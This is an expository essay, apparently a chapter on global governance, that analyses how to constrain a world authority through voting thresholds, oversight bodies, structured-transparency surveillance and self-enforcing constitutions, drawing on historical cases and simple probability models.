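### Deudney's alternative to a world state

Early supporters of world government knew it might become a despotism. They proposed many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rely on, according to *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024). Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, therefore wants to avoid building a world state. Instead, states would bind one another in a union that restrains the use of nuclear weapons, and no central body would be much better armed than its member states.

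Under the plan, states would first inventory all the uranium and plutonium suitable for bombs, which Deudney thinks would roughly fill a high school gymnasium. They would then stop producing plutonium and enrich less uranium. They would also dismantle all deployed weapons. Each state could keep the ability to rebuild some, but only at isolated, heavily defended sites that the others monitored. A leader who wanted to use a nuclear weapon would first have to make one, which would take time and be hard to hide.

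The extra time would let more people take part in the decision. Deudney wants "concurrent authorities", meaning that more than one actor would have to approve any nuclear use. As Jebari and Adler summarize his earlier papers, these authorities would be separate, so that nobody could centralize control of the weapons. States would write matching restraints into their own constitutions. Courts could try individual leaders who broke the rules, but there would be no general enforcer above the states, and members could withdraw.

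Deudney also wants schools in every member state to teach children what nuclear weapons do, and he wants leaders to swear oaths to the union. He suggests occasionally setting off a nuclear bomb in a remote place, with the people responsible for nuclear weapons sitting at the minimum safe distance.

In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, the historian Campbell Craig thinks this couldn't work. He expects that only the United States could lead the union, and that Russia and China would refuse to disarm under American leadership, just as the United States would refuse under theirs. If some nuclear states stayed out, the members would have to keep weapons for defense, and the world would be much as it is now. Even if every state joined, bombs are small and easy to hide, so the union would need strong powers to find them. Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on the weapons of war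 would reliably solve the problem.

His first objection also counts against his own solution, since he accepts that states wouldn't submit to a world state that one of them dominated. The claim that only the United States could lead is also weaker now that China has become more powerful. But the objection about hidden bombs is strong. Deudney can reply that bomb material is scarce and gives off detectable radiation, and that other states could rebuild their own weapons if they caught a cheat. Whether this would be enough depends on how quickly they could rebuild, which Deudney doesn't estimate. If they needed three months, a state with ten hidden bombs would have a nuclear monopoly for that time.

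The plan would also be much harder to apply to diseases. A pathogen can grow from a tiny sample and gives off no radiation, so an inventory of the world's stock would be out of date within days. And a union of mutual restraint is best at stopping its members from acting. That suits nuclear weapons, because a failure to use one is seldom a disaster, but a failure to act on a dangerous laboratory may be.

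### The Chicago draft

The Chicago committee accepted a world government with its own armed forces, but tried to keep command of them separate from the rest of the government. Its draft gives a Chamber of Guardians exclusive control of the forces, so the chancellor and cabinet, who run the daily business of government, have no command over them. The chamber has seven voting members: the president and six members of the 99-seat World Council, the main lawmaking body. The Council and the Grand Tribunal, a court of 60 justices, elect those six together for three-year terms. The draft bars serving officers from the chamber and allows each of the world's nine regions, as it defines them, at most two of the seven votes.

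The separation is weaker than it looks, because the president holds the executive power, can propose laws, chairs the Chamber, where he can let the chancellor cast his vote, and is chief justice. Sensibly, he may not judge his own disputes with the Council and serves only one six-year term. But he appoints the justices unless two-thirds of the Council object, and removing him takes three-quarters of the Council and three-quarters of the justices, so 16 of the 60 justices can keep him in office. Since 12 seats on the court come up every three years, a president would normally appoint about 24 justices in one term, and the first president would appoint all 60.

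The Guardians have troubling powers. If a majority of the Guardians expects a rebellion in a region, those from that region lose their seats unless all the others agree to keep them, although the Council and the Tribunal choose the replacements. The Council has to approve the Guardians' normal budget, but in an emergency they can take extra money and account for it afterward. They can keep their strategic decisions secret. They also decide how many troops each member state may have, so the states would depend on the Guardians for the troops they would need to resist them.

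Taking the president out of the Chamber and the court, and letting someone else appoint the justices, would fix much of this. The draft would still need a rule for how many Guardians must agree before they use force.

### How many people must agree

Suppose nine people hold the keys to a dangerous power, such as the use of troops. Each has a 10 percent chance of falling under the control of somebody who wants to misuse that power. Each also has a 10 percent chance of failing to authorize its use when a real emergency requires it, perhaps because he is afraid or can't be reached. Assume for now that these chances are independent, so one keyholder's failure doesn't change the odds for the others.

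If five must agree, misuse requires at least five captured keyholders. The chance of exactly five is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.083 percent, where 126 is the number of ways to choose five people from nine. Adding the chances of six, seven, eight and nine brings the total to about 0.09 percent. The chance of paralysis is the same, because it also takes at least five wrong refusals to leave four or fewer willing keyholders. The table gives the results for other thresholds.

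| Keyholders who must agree | Chance of misuse | Chance of paralysis in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | one in a billion | 61% |

Requiring everyone to agree almost eliminates misuse, but the group would then fail to act in most emergencies. Assume that emergencies and opportunities for misuse are equally common. Raising the number of votes required from five to six adds nine times as much risk of paralysis as it removes in risk of misuse, so it is worthwhile only if misuse would do more than nine times as much harm as paralysis. Raising it from six to seven is worthwhile only if misuse would do more than 729 times as much harm.

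That could still be the right choice for some powers. A wrongful attack by the world's only army might lead to permanent tyranny, and the keyholders will change many times. If nine new people take over every ten years, with the same chances of capture, the chance that some group in a thousand years has five or more captured members is about 8.5 percent, while the chance that one has seven or more is only about 0.03 percent. The number of keyholders also matters. If four of the seven Guardians in the Chicago draft could order an attack, the chances of misuse and paralysis would each be about 0.27 percent, three times as high as with five out of nine.

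An enemy might also try to paralyze the authority. Under a seven-vote rule, kidnapping three keyholders would prevent any action. Substitutes would help, but each would be another person to bribe or threaten.

### When the keyholders fail together

The most doubtful assumption is that the keyholders fail independently. Suppose four of the nine come from allied states, and there is a 10 percent chance that one government gains control of all four at once. The other five remain independent. If five votes are enough, a captured bloc needs only one more, and the chance of misuse rises from 0.09 percent with nine independent keyholders to about 4.1 percent. Requiring seven votes brings it back to 0.09 percent.

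The same bloc can also prevent action. If its members refuse together 10 percent of the time, the chance of paralysis under a seven-vote rule is about 10.8 percent, roughly double the earlier figure. So it is better to choose keyholders who have little in common than to keep raising the threshold. The Chicago committee's limit of two votes per region partly achieves this. But allied states may lie in different regions, and nine people from nine countries may have gone to the same university or owe money to the same bank.

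A shared source of information is worse, because honest keyholders can all make the same mistake. Suppose all nine rely on one intelligence agency, and there is a 2 percent chance that a false report persuades them all to attack an innocent country. The chance of a wrongful attack is then about 2.1 percent with a five-vote rule and 2 percent if all nine must agree. Requiring unanimity would add almost no extra protection, and would still bring a 61 percent chance of paralysis.

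A second agency, with its own staff and sources, would help much more. Suppose the keyholders could act only when both agencies reported the danger. If each agency had an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of two false alarms would be 0.04 percent. But if each also had an independent 2 percent chance of missing a real danger, the rule would stop the keyholders from acting on about 4 percent of real dangers. It might be best to require both reports before an attack and only one before a brief inspection. Founders could split permission to open surveillance records in a similar way.

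### The Security Council veto

Giving several parties a veto raises the chance that one of them will wrongly block a decision. In the UN Security Council, most decisions need nine of the 15 members' votes, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block any decision by voting against it, except on matters of procedure. If each of the five had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking a decision, at least one would do so 41 percent of the time.

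The permanent members usually use their vetoes to protect themselves or their allies. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, although 11 members voted for the resolution. It has also vetoed more than a dozen drafts about the war in Syria, whose government was its ally. The United States has repeatedly vetoed drafts critical of Israel, including several demanding a ceasefire in Gaza. The Council is therefore most likely to be paralyzed when a war involves a great power, which is also when the war would be most dangerous.

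Permanent members have cast roughly 300 vetoes since 1946, while the Council has adopted more than 2,700 resolutions. These counts understate the veto's effect, because diplomats often drop proposals they expect someone to veto. But the veto doesn't cause every failure. In April 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Council voted to shrink its peacekeeping force there to 270 people. Nobody vetoed the cut, because no powerful member wanted to send troops.

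The great powers probably wouldn't have joined the UN without the veto, which also prevents the Council from ordering a war against a country with nuclear weapons. Some of the vetoes counted as paralysis may have prevented something worse. Craig recounts that in 1946 the United States proposed that no country could veto the punishment of states that secretly built atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. But the veto doesn't stop the countries that hold it from acting without the Council's approval. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without asking for a Council vote, which it expected to lose.

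Madison thought an official with an absolute veto might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A global authority could limit the abuse by making keyholders abstain from votes about their own country. The UN Charter has a rule like this, but it applies only to the peaceful settlement of disputes, so Russia could vote on its invasion of Ukraine. Even with such a rule, a state could ask an ally to vote no on its behalf, which is another reason not to let any single vote block a decision.

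### Starting, continuing and stopping

Different stages of an operation can have different voting thresholds. In March 2011 the Security Council authorized UN members to use force to protect civilians in Libya. Russia and China abstained. NATO kept bombing until the government fell, and Russia and China complained that this went far beyond protecting civilians. Like the sanctions on Iraq, the authorization had no expiry date, so Western permanent members could veto any attempt to end it. When Russia vetoed a resolution on Syria that October, its ambassador cited Libya as a reason. If Russia had been able to end the operation in Libya after 90 days, it might have been more willing to let another one start.

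Suppose a danger has passed, and each of nine keyholders has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly wanting to continue the operation. If stopping takes seven votes, any three keyholders can keep the operation going, and there is a 5.3 percent chance that at least three will want to. If the operation instead expires unless seven vote to continue, the chance that it wrongly continues falls to 0.0003 percent. But if each keyholder also has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly wanting to stop while the danger is real, this second rule has a 5.3 percent chance of ending the operation too soon. An enemy who knows the expiry date may also try to hold out until then.

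The Chicago draft rightly makes a state of emergency hard to declare and renew, but it also makes one too hard to end early without the Guardians' support. If the Guardians propose an emergency, two-thirds of the Council and two-thirds of the Tribunal must approve it, and it lasts at most six months. Renewal requires the same steps, so 34 of the 99 Council members can block it. Ending an emergency early takes simple majorities of both bodies if the Guardians propose it, but three-quarters of both if they don't. The Council therefore needs 66 votes to start an emergency but 75 to end one early against the Guardians' wishes. It would be better to let a simple majority end an emergency at any time.

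The right thresholds depend on how much harm an action does and how easily someone can undo it. For an authority with nine keyholders, they might look like this:

| Action | Votes to start | Votes to continue | What happens without enough votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing one laboratory | 3, for 72 hours | 5, every six months | The laboratory reopens |
| Using armed force | 7 | 7, every 30 days | The troops withdraw |
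| Guarding seized pathogens or warheads | 5 | None | The guards stay until 7 keyholders vote to release them |

Three votes are enough to close a laboratory because a mistaken closure lasts only three days and the authority can compensate the owner. The same three keyholders shouldn't be able to close it again the following week, or they could keep it shut without winning five votes. Armed force needs seven votes from the start, since nobody can undo the deaths it may cause. The guards are an exception to the rule that coercive measures should lapse, because they shouldn't leave a store of smallpox unattended when three keyholders miss a meeting.

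## Watch the authority

Keyholders who vote every 30 days on whether troops should stay need to know what the troops have been doing. A judge deciding why an inspector closed a laboratory needs the inspector's files. If keyholders and judges learn about the authority only from its own reports, the officials they are supposed to check will control what they know.

Even honest reports would reveal little about whether the authority was doing its job. Suppose the chance of a terrible pandemic would be 2 percent a year without it. A decade with no such pandemic would then be 82 percent likely if the authority did nothing and certain if it worked perfectly, so such a decade would be almost no evidence that the authority works.

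Overseers can get better evidence by staging attacks. In 2015, American news media reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A global authority's overseers could order harmless DNA that resembles part of a dangerous virus and see whether anyone stopped the order. But such tests measure skill, not whether officials would dare to close a laboratory in a powerful member state.

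### When the reasons are secret

The authority may sometimes be right to hide its reasons. In Bostrom's story about easily made atomic bombs, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the method and wants his colleagues to stop publishing related work. Few of them will stop unless he tells them why, but telling them would spread the knowledge he is trying to contain. An official who had to explain in open court why she had closed a field of biology would face the same choice.

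In a note, Bostrom writes that opponents of a ban on nuclear physics might argue that a government which keeps justifying draconian actions with secret information will be "dangerously unaccountable to its citizens". A similar belief led the American magazine *The Progressive* to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. The opponents' argument is strong, because an official who is allowed to answer "I can't tell you why" can do so whether the danger is real or invented.

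Letting more people see the secret is also risky. If each overseer has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent with ten overseers and 63 percent with a hundred. But ten people are easier to bribe or frighten than a hundred. Founders can ease this problem by separating the dangerous facts from the rest. The recipe for a virus has to stay secret, but the authority can usually disclose how many laboratories it closed, which countries they were in and which rule its officials relied on.

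### What each kind of watcher can find

| Safeguard | What it can bring to light | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of money and staff | Secret programs, bribes, and jobs for one faction's supporters | Abuse that costs nothing extra |
| Logs of every use of power | Searches without permission, and repeated searches for the same person | Anything officials do outside the system |
| Inspectors with their own access | Weapons, prisoners or files missing from the official records | Places they don't know to visit |
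| Protected whistleblowers | Motives, and orders that nobody wrote down | Plots among a small and loyal group |
| Rival expert assessments | Exaggerated dangers, and neglected ones | Mistakes that all the experts share |
| Delayed publication | Patterns across many cases, and odd readings of the law | Abuse that does its damage before the release date |

A log is useful only if officials can't rewrite it. A common method gives each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that anyone who changes an old entry also has to change every later one. If outsiders keep copies of the latest code, they can detect the change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a related design for software that assesses grant applications. The software runs in a sealed part of the computer and signs each result before releasing it. A tamper-evident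 log stays outside the sealed part, where others can check it. Overseers could use a log like this to confirm that every search of private messages had a valid order behind it, without reading the messages.

An ordinary log would not record inaction, because nobody makes an entry when nothing happens. An inspector's warning should automatically open an entry that stays open until a named official acts or explains why not, as the mandate requires.

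Whistleblowers need someone outside the authority to whom they can legally report even secret matters, and they need protection for their jobs and pensions. Rival experts need their own data, just as the keyholders need a second intelligence agency.

Publication can be delayed until a secret has lost most of its value. ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, reports that a court renewed its approval of a large surveillance program on March 18, 2025, and that the public release followed on September 12. A six-month delay still leaves time to dismiss the people responsible for any abuse, while a 30-year delay would mostly help historians. Founders could set a default date for releasing each record and require a vote of the overseers to postpone it.

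Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and rarely give any of the work to people with different motives. He finds this encouraging, because it means designers haven't yet tried many of the obvious improvements. It could also mean that the people who run such systems don't want those improvements.

### Searching without seeing everything

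Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a way to make a surveillance system less dangerous. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they legitimately needed.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the simple example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without anyone seeing what is inside. Most searches reveal far more. Police who need one moment of a surveillance video usually get the whole recording, including everybody who walked past, and once they have a copy it is hard to control what they do with it. If a supervisor watches the police, the supervisor sees everything too.

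Software can make a search more like the dog's. Suppose investigators believe someone is buying pieces of a virus's DNA from several companies so that no single order looks suspicious.

1. The investigators write a program that looks for any customer whose combined orders would make up most of the virus.
2. A judge, a scientist, a privacy commissioner and a representative of the companies examine the program. It can run only if at least three of them approve it.
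3. A computer loads the program into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't read. The chip issues a signed code identifying the software inside it, and each company checks that this is the approved program.
4. The companies send in their order records, encrypted and signed, so that nobody can add a false order to frame a customer.
5. The program releases only the names that match. If three customers out of two million do, the investigators see three names.
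6. The enclave deletes the records, while a log outside it keeps the request and the approvals. Investigators who want to read the three customers' messages have to make a new request.

The virus's genetic sequence can also go into the enclave encrypted, so the companies can help without learning what makes it dangerous. This solves part of Szilard's problem. But at least one person approving the search has to look at the sequence, because otherwise the investigators could search for something else.

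Bostrom also imagines software that sends anonymized footage of a suspicious act to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities would get the original footage only if at least ten of them thought the act worth investigating.

### What these systems cannot prevent

Structured transparency enforces whatever rules its designers choose. Trask and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could protect everyone's data perfectly and still use the results to manipulate people. If the judge, the scientist and the commissioner all wanted to find the government's critics, the six steps would let them do it efficiently, and the log would show that they had followed the rules.

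Officials could also bypass the system by having a camera send one video feed to the enclave and another to a private office. Bostrom adds that even a system that worked as intended might inspire others to build surveillance systems without the same democratic safeguards.

A further weakness is that the enclave's secrecy depends on the chip's manufacturer and the computer's owner not working together to break it. Relying on this may be reasonable when they are separate companies with reputations to protect, but a global authority might be able to give orders to both. Secure multi-party computation instead lets several parties jointly calculate an answer from data that none of them can read alone. It is slower because their computers must exchange many messages, but officials who wanted to break the secrecy would have to coerce several parties, which should preferably be in different countries.

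### What people have built so far

Most recent work in this area lets outsiders test a company's artificial intelligence without seeing its secrets. This is a fair model for overseers who need to examine an authority's files. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials that used software from the nonprofit OpenMined. In one, researchers studied the French video site Dailymotion without seeing its data and found that it did not disproportionately recommend highly suggestive videos. In the other, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the company Anthropic put an AI model and a set of biology questions into a secure enclave, which ran only code that both had approved. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

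The second trial was a rehearsal, because it used an old model that anyone could download and questions that were public. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that the evaluators could only run a standard set of questions and the model's owner had to disclose its architecture.

In a later pilot with real secrets, described in *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a private Google DeepMind model with unpublished prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. Neither side could see the other's material, and code ran only when both had approved it. The computing overhead was less than 5 percent. The slow part was getting people to agree on contracts and review the code.

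The pilot also had gaps that would matter more in a global authority. The evaluators couldn't inspect all the code, because replacing Google's private software would have taken too much work. Google's own services checked the chip's signed report, so the company being examined helped verify the examination. Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off, so an authority that ran the computers could stop an inquiry into itself.

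Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's deployments so far, the system's owner could refuse any question. They want laws that would compel owners to accept important research. A global authority's overseers would need, from the start, the right to have their questions accepted, since officials with something to hide would approve harmless questions and refuse any that could expose them.

Overseers who work closely with the people they watch may find more, but they also become less independent. After one outside audit of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their methods. That is probably true, but a dishonest company could have used the same knowledge to hide things.

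### A court that meets in secret

The United States has had a similar problem with its Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Congress created it in 1978 to decide whether the government may spy on suspected foreign agents inside the country. The judges meet in secret and usually hear only from the government. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the government filed 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025, and the court approved all of them, after changing eight.

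Critics call the court a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Walton (2013), replied in letters to Congress that the court's approval figures count only final applications. The government normally submits a draft at least seven days before the final application. A lawyer on the court's staff reviews it, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge then indicates his likely decision, and the government may change the application or drop it. In three months of 2013, the court's review led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of the matters submitted, though Walton admitted that deciding what counted as a substantive change was sometimes a judgment call.

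The courts' administrative office counts the drafts too, and its 2025 figures look very different. They cover physical searches as well as electronic surveillance.

| Result for the 257 proposed applications | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

The counting method also makes it hard to track the court's decisions over time. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court denied 26 applications in full in 2017, compared with 21 rejections in its first 40 years or so. Some of that increase may come from counting drafts.

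Walton's reply convincingly answers the charge that the judges approve whatever they receive. He also points out that judges approve an even higher share of requests under other federal wiretap procedures, refusing only five of 13,593 from 2008 through 2012. But the public radio station KBIA (2013) noted that the process he describes could equally lead to the accusation that the court works too closely with government lawyers, since the court's staff may meet them two or three times a week. Walton's letter says that in other periods they meet only once or twice a month.

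An approval rate can't show how many applications the judges should have refused, because the judges depend on the government for the facts. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The judges had relied on what the applications said, but the Justice Department's inspector general could read the FBI's own files, and he later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications.

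The number of approvals also doesn't show how much each one allows. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor, showed the public that the court had allowed the government to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law didn't permit this. Snowden had fled the country and faced espionage charges, which would discourage most people from following his example.

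Officials may also have powers that the court doesn't supervise. In 2025 the FBI made 29,203 requests through national security letters, which let it demand certain bank, credit and communications records without a judge's prior approval. These letters are less intrusive than wiretaps, but a global authority's overseers should know every way it can get information, including those that don't need a court's approval.

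### Inspectors who became spies

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council sent inspectors to Iraq to find and destroy its chemical, biological and long-range missile programs. They were effective, supervising the destruction of more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions. The inspectors also noticed that Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

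The inspectors depended on governments. Member states lent most of the inspection staff, and the United States supplied photographs from a spy plane. As Iraq became better at hiding things, the inspectors began listening to its security forces' radio traffic to learn what they were moving. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections for its own espionage, including by hiding listening equipment in the inspectors' video monitoring system without telling them.

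By then the inspections had stopped. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and Iraq refused to let them return. The spying was only one reason, since Iraq had obstructed them from the start, but it gave Iraq a good argument and made it harder for other countries to defend the inspectors. The organization that replaced them employed its own staff, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors.

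A global authority's overseers would be an even better target for spies than UN weapons inspectors, because they could enter every member state and might see the authority's own weapons. Founders could copy Hans Blix's rule that inspectors accept intelligence from governments but give none back, and could have technicians from rival countries examine all monitoring equipment. Blix's rule would leave the overseers with less intelligence, because governments share less when they get nothing in return.

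### How much detection is worth

Suppose an official is thinking about using the surveillance files against an opponent. She gains *G* if nobody finds out and suffers a net loss of *L* if somebody catches her, and the chance of being caught is *p*. The abuse doesn't pay if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*,

which is the same as *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the gain is 10 and the loss is 40, *p* must exceed 10/50, or 20 percent. If the authority can reduce its own penalty to 2, perhaps because it chooses the disciplinary board, *p* must exceed 10/12, or 83 percent.

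| Gain (*G*) | Loss if caught (*L*) | Chance of being caught must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 10 | 0 | no chance is high enough |
| 1,000 | 40 | 96% |

Making up for weak penalties takes many more watchers. If each watcher has an independent 8 percent chance of catching the abuse, three are enough when the penalty is a loss of 40, but 22 are needed when the loss is 2. The last row of the table is closer to usurpation, where the prize is control of the world and an ordinary penalty would hardly matter.

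The condition applies only to people who weigh their chances. It wouldn't stop drift, because nobody decides to drift. It also may not deter an official who sincerely believes she is saving humanity, since she may count the gain as enormous. Overseers might still discover these failures in time for others to correct them.

The calculation also assumes that somebody punishes every official who is caught. Suppose overseers detect 90 percent of abuses, but only a fifth of the officials they report suffer the loss of 40, while the rest keep what they gained. The chance of being punished is then 18 percent, and abuse still pays. Detecting every abuse would raise that chance only to 20 percent, the break-even point. Detection therefore does little to deter abuse unless somebody can impose the loss, and an authority that commands the police won't reliably impose it on itself.

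## Make the limits hold when nobody stands above the authority

In a country, a prosecutor, a parliament or, at worst, a foreign army can punish officials who abuse their power, but nobody stands above a singleton. Bostrom defines a singleton as having a decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, including internal ones, and a court that can overrule the agency looks like an internal threat. Either the agency can defeat the court, in which case the court's limits last only as long as the agency tolerates them, or it can't, in which case the world doesn't seem to have a singleton.

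The contradiction disappears if the agency is the whole constitutional order. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic", so supremacy could belong to the assembly, executive, court and voters acting together under agreed rules, and to none of them alone. Similarly, English lawyers traditionally held that sovereignty belonged to the king in parliament rather than to the king alone. Such an order could put down any rebellion, while any one of these bodies could still lose a dispute with the others.

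Suppose the executive commands every soldier, drone and police officer. The court orders its head to release a prisoner, and she refuses. The assembly dismisses her, and she stays in her office. The constitutional order is supreme only if enough armed people obey the court instead of her. If they obey her, she is the singleton's highest agency, whatever the wording of the mandate. If they split evenly, there is a civil war and, for the moment, no singleton. So every limit depends on whom armed people would obey in a dispute, and why.

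A ruler may have reasons to want limits. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders to release him, so that he could hear the Sirens and live. Michael Munger, in Cato Unbound's *Can an Omnipotent Government Make a Rock Bigger Than It Can Lift?* (2008), argues that rulers can gain in the same way by giving up the power to have every command obeyed. England's government, for example, gained the ability to borrow freely to pay for its army and navy. Anthony de Jasay is more skeptical in Cato Unbound's *Government, Bound or Unbound?* (2008), pointing out that Ulysses had shipmates, while a government may have nobody able to tie it up, or only people who want to untie it as much as it does. He compares constitutional limits to a padlock whose wearer can reach the key, which delays the wearer but prevents nothing. Delay can still be valuable because it gives other people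 time to act together.

### Who guards the guardians

If inspectors need watching, so do the people who watch them, and the chain of guardians seems to go on forever. Hurwicz (2007) took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only his own. Hurwicz argued, contrary to some economists, that an equilibrium can still need enforcement, because the calculation usually covers only legal strategies. A keyholder choosing between yes and no may do best by voting honestly, but he can also sell his vote or have the other keyholders arrested. Founders have to include those moves when they work out what he will do.

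Hurwicz didn't think the chain had to be endless. He suggested several ways to end it:

- Some people, whom he called intervenors, have both the principles to obey the rules and the power or prestige to make others obey. He thought them rare but real.
- Voters can act as the top guardians by removing supervisors who let their staff break the law.
- Guards can watch one another in a circle. The first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third.
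- Ambitious officials may expose corruption to advance their careers. In one case he described, staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting that helped their own careers.
- A machine can sometimes do the job, like the spikes that slash a car's tires if it leaves a parking lot by the wrong exit.

Hurwicz noted that the circle works only if the watching succeeds. The three guards can also agree to steal the treasure together. If it is worth $90 million and they split it equally, a reward for reporting the plot has to be larger than $30 million. No affordable reward matches a share in control of the world. Relying on an official's ambition is more promising, but only if his next job depends on somebody outside the plot. Voters are the best of these answers for a global authority, if they can still vote and can agree on when to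 remove somebody.

### When two groups resist together

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this agreement as the central problem. Its game has a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can violate the rights of one group, both or neither, and loses power only if both groups resist.

In this illustrative example, holding office is worth 10 to the ruler, and each of two groups has property worth 10. Robbing a group moves 5 from it to the ruler. A group that resists loses 1, and if both resist, the ruler loses everything and the victim gets its property back. If he robs nobody, all three have 10. If he robs group A, the results are as follows.

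| Who resists | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Only A | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| Only B | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| Both | 0 | 9 | 9 |

B always does better by not joining A's resistance. A knows this and doesn't waste effort resisting alone, so the ruler robs A and keeps his job. Robbing both groups would be riskier for him, because each would end up with 9 if they resisted together and only 5 if they didn't.

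B's reasoning changes if the game goes on for years and B might be the next victim. Suppose B values each year at 90 percent of the year before, so that losing 1 every year from next year on is as bad as losing 9 now. If helping A would stop all future robberies, B should help whenever its yearly chance of being robbed would otherwise be above about 2 percent. That is a low threshold, but the ruler can raise it cheaply by paying B. If he gives B 1 a year out of the 5 he takes from A, B should help only if it thinks its yearly risk would otherwise be above about 24 percent.

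The two groups also have to recognize the same acts as violations. If the mandate promises "fair treatment", B can tell itself that A deserved what it got. With a rule that nobody may spend more than 48 hours in a cell without seeing a judge, both groups can count the hours, and each knows the other can too. Weingast applied the idea to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The following year Parliament listed things the king could no longer do, such as raising taxes without its consent.

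*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* finds three conditions in the literature for a self-enforcing constitution. Its limits must be public and clear, it must be a bargain that benefits both rulers and citizens, and it must be inclusive. Econlib quotes Weingast's advice that a constitution should lower the stakes of politics by protecting what citizens hold dear. Otherwise, as Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* explains, people who feel threatened will often support action outside the constitution. A global authority with no power over religion, land or language would give citizens less reason to back a coup.

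It is harder to say whether people would resist. In *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders*, Apolte (2022) describes James Fearon's view that a clear signal, such as a rigged election, may be enough to bring the public out to protest. Apolte replies that where democracy is already weak, each person would rather let others protest, because protesters risk injury or prison while everyone shares the benefit if they win. He adds that almost any outcome is possible in a repeated game, including one in which everybody submits forever.

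The historical record is discouraging for founders. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 have a half-life of 16 years. If the failure rate is constant, about 4 percent of the survivors fail each year and only 1.3 percent of constitutions last a century. The American constitution did far better. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) judges that it was self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery, which led to the Civil War.

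### Why a ruler might want people who can depose him

Besides citizens, a ruler has to worry about the supporters he depends on. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) asked why anyone would fight for a leader who could break his promises once he had won.

In Myerson's model, whoever rules an island collects its income but has to fight challengers who arrive at random. The ruler recruits captains, who bear the cost of battle and get their wages afterward. In his main numerical example, the income is 90 a year and a challenger arrives every five years on average. (Myerson doesn't name the unit of time, but years fit his numbers.) Each side has 30 captains, so both are equally likely to win. A captain needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, and paying all 30 leaves the ruler with 15 a year.

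A ruler who keeps his promises has prospects worth 15/0.15, or 100, after allowing for the 5 percent discount rate and the chance of defeat. If he pays nobody, he can spend the whole 90 a year until the next challenger arrives and defeats him, which is worth 90/0.25, or 360. He would therefore cheat, and because the captains know this, none of them will fight for him.

If the captains can depose the ruler as soon as he cheats, he gains nothing by cheating, so they can believe his promises. Meeting to compare notes isn't enough, because the captains could then only stay home during the next battle, and the ruler already expects that when he cheats. He is therefore better off with a court of supporters who can depose him. Myerson suggests that a written constitution can be protected in the same way. If a ruler has always promised his supporters to obey it, they will see a violation as cheating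 one of their own.

In June 1215, barons forced such a court on King John of England. Magna Carta let 25 barons seize his castles and lands if he broke its terms. The pope annulled it that August at John's request, and a civil war followed. Most of the 25 were John's enemies, so he gained little by keeping the bargain. A body that can dismiss the head of a global authority should include people whose support she needs and who want her to succeed.

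Myerson admits that rulers like Stalin abused their own courtiers, and explains that they did so by spreading suspicion until nobody dared to act with anyone else. He regards these cases as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged their leader. The founders of a singleton could make the same mistake and might be unable to correct it.

### What might fail at world scale

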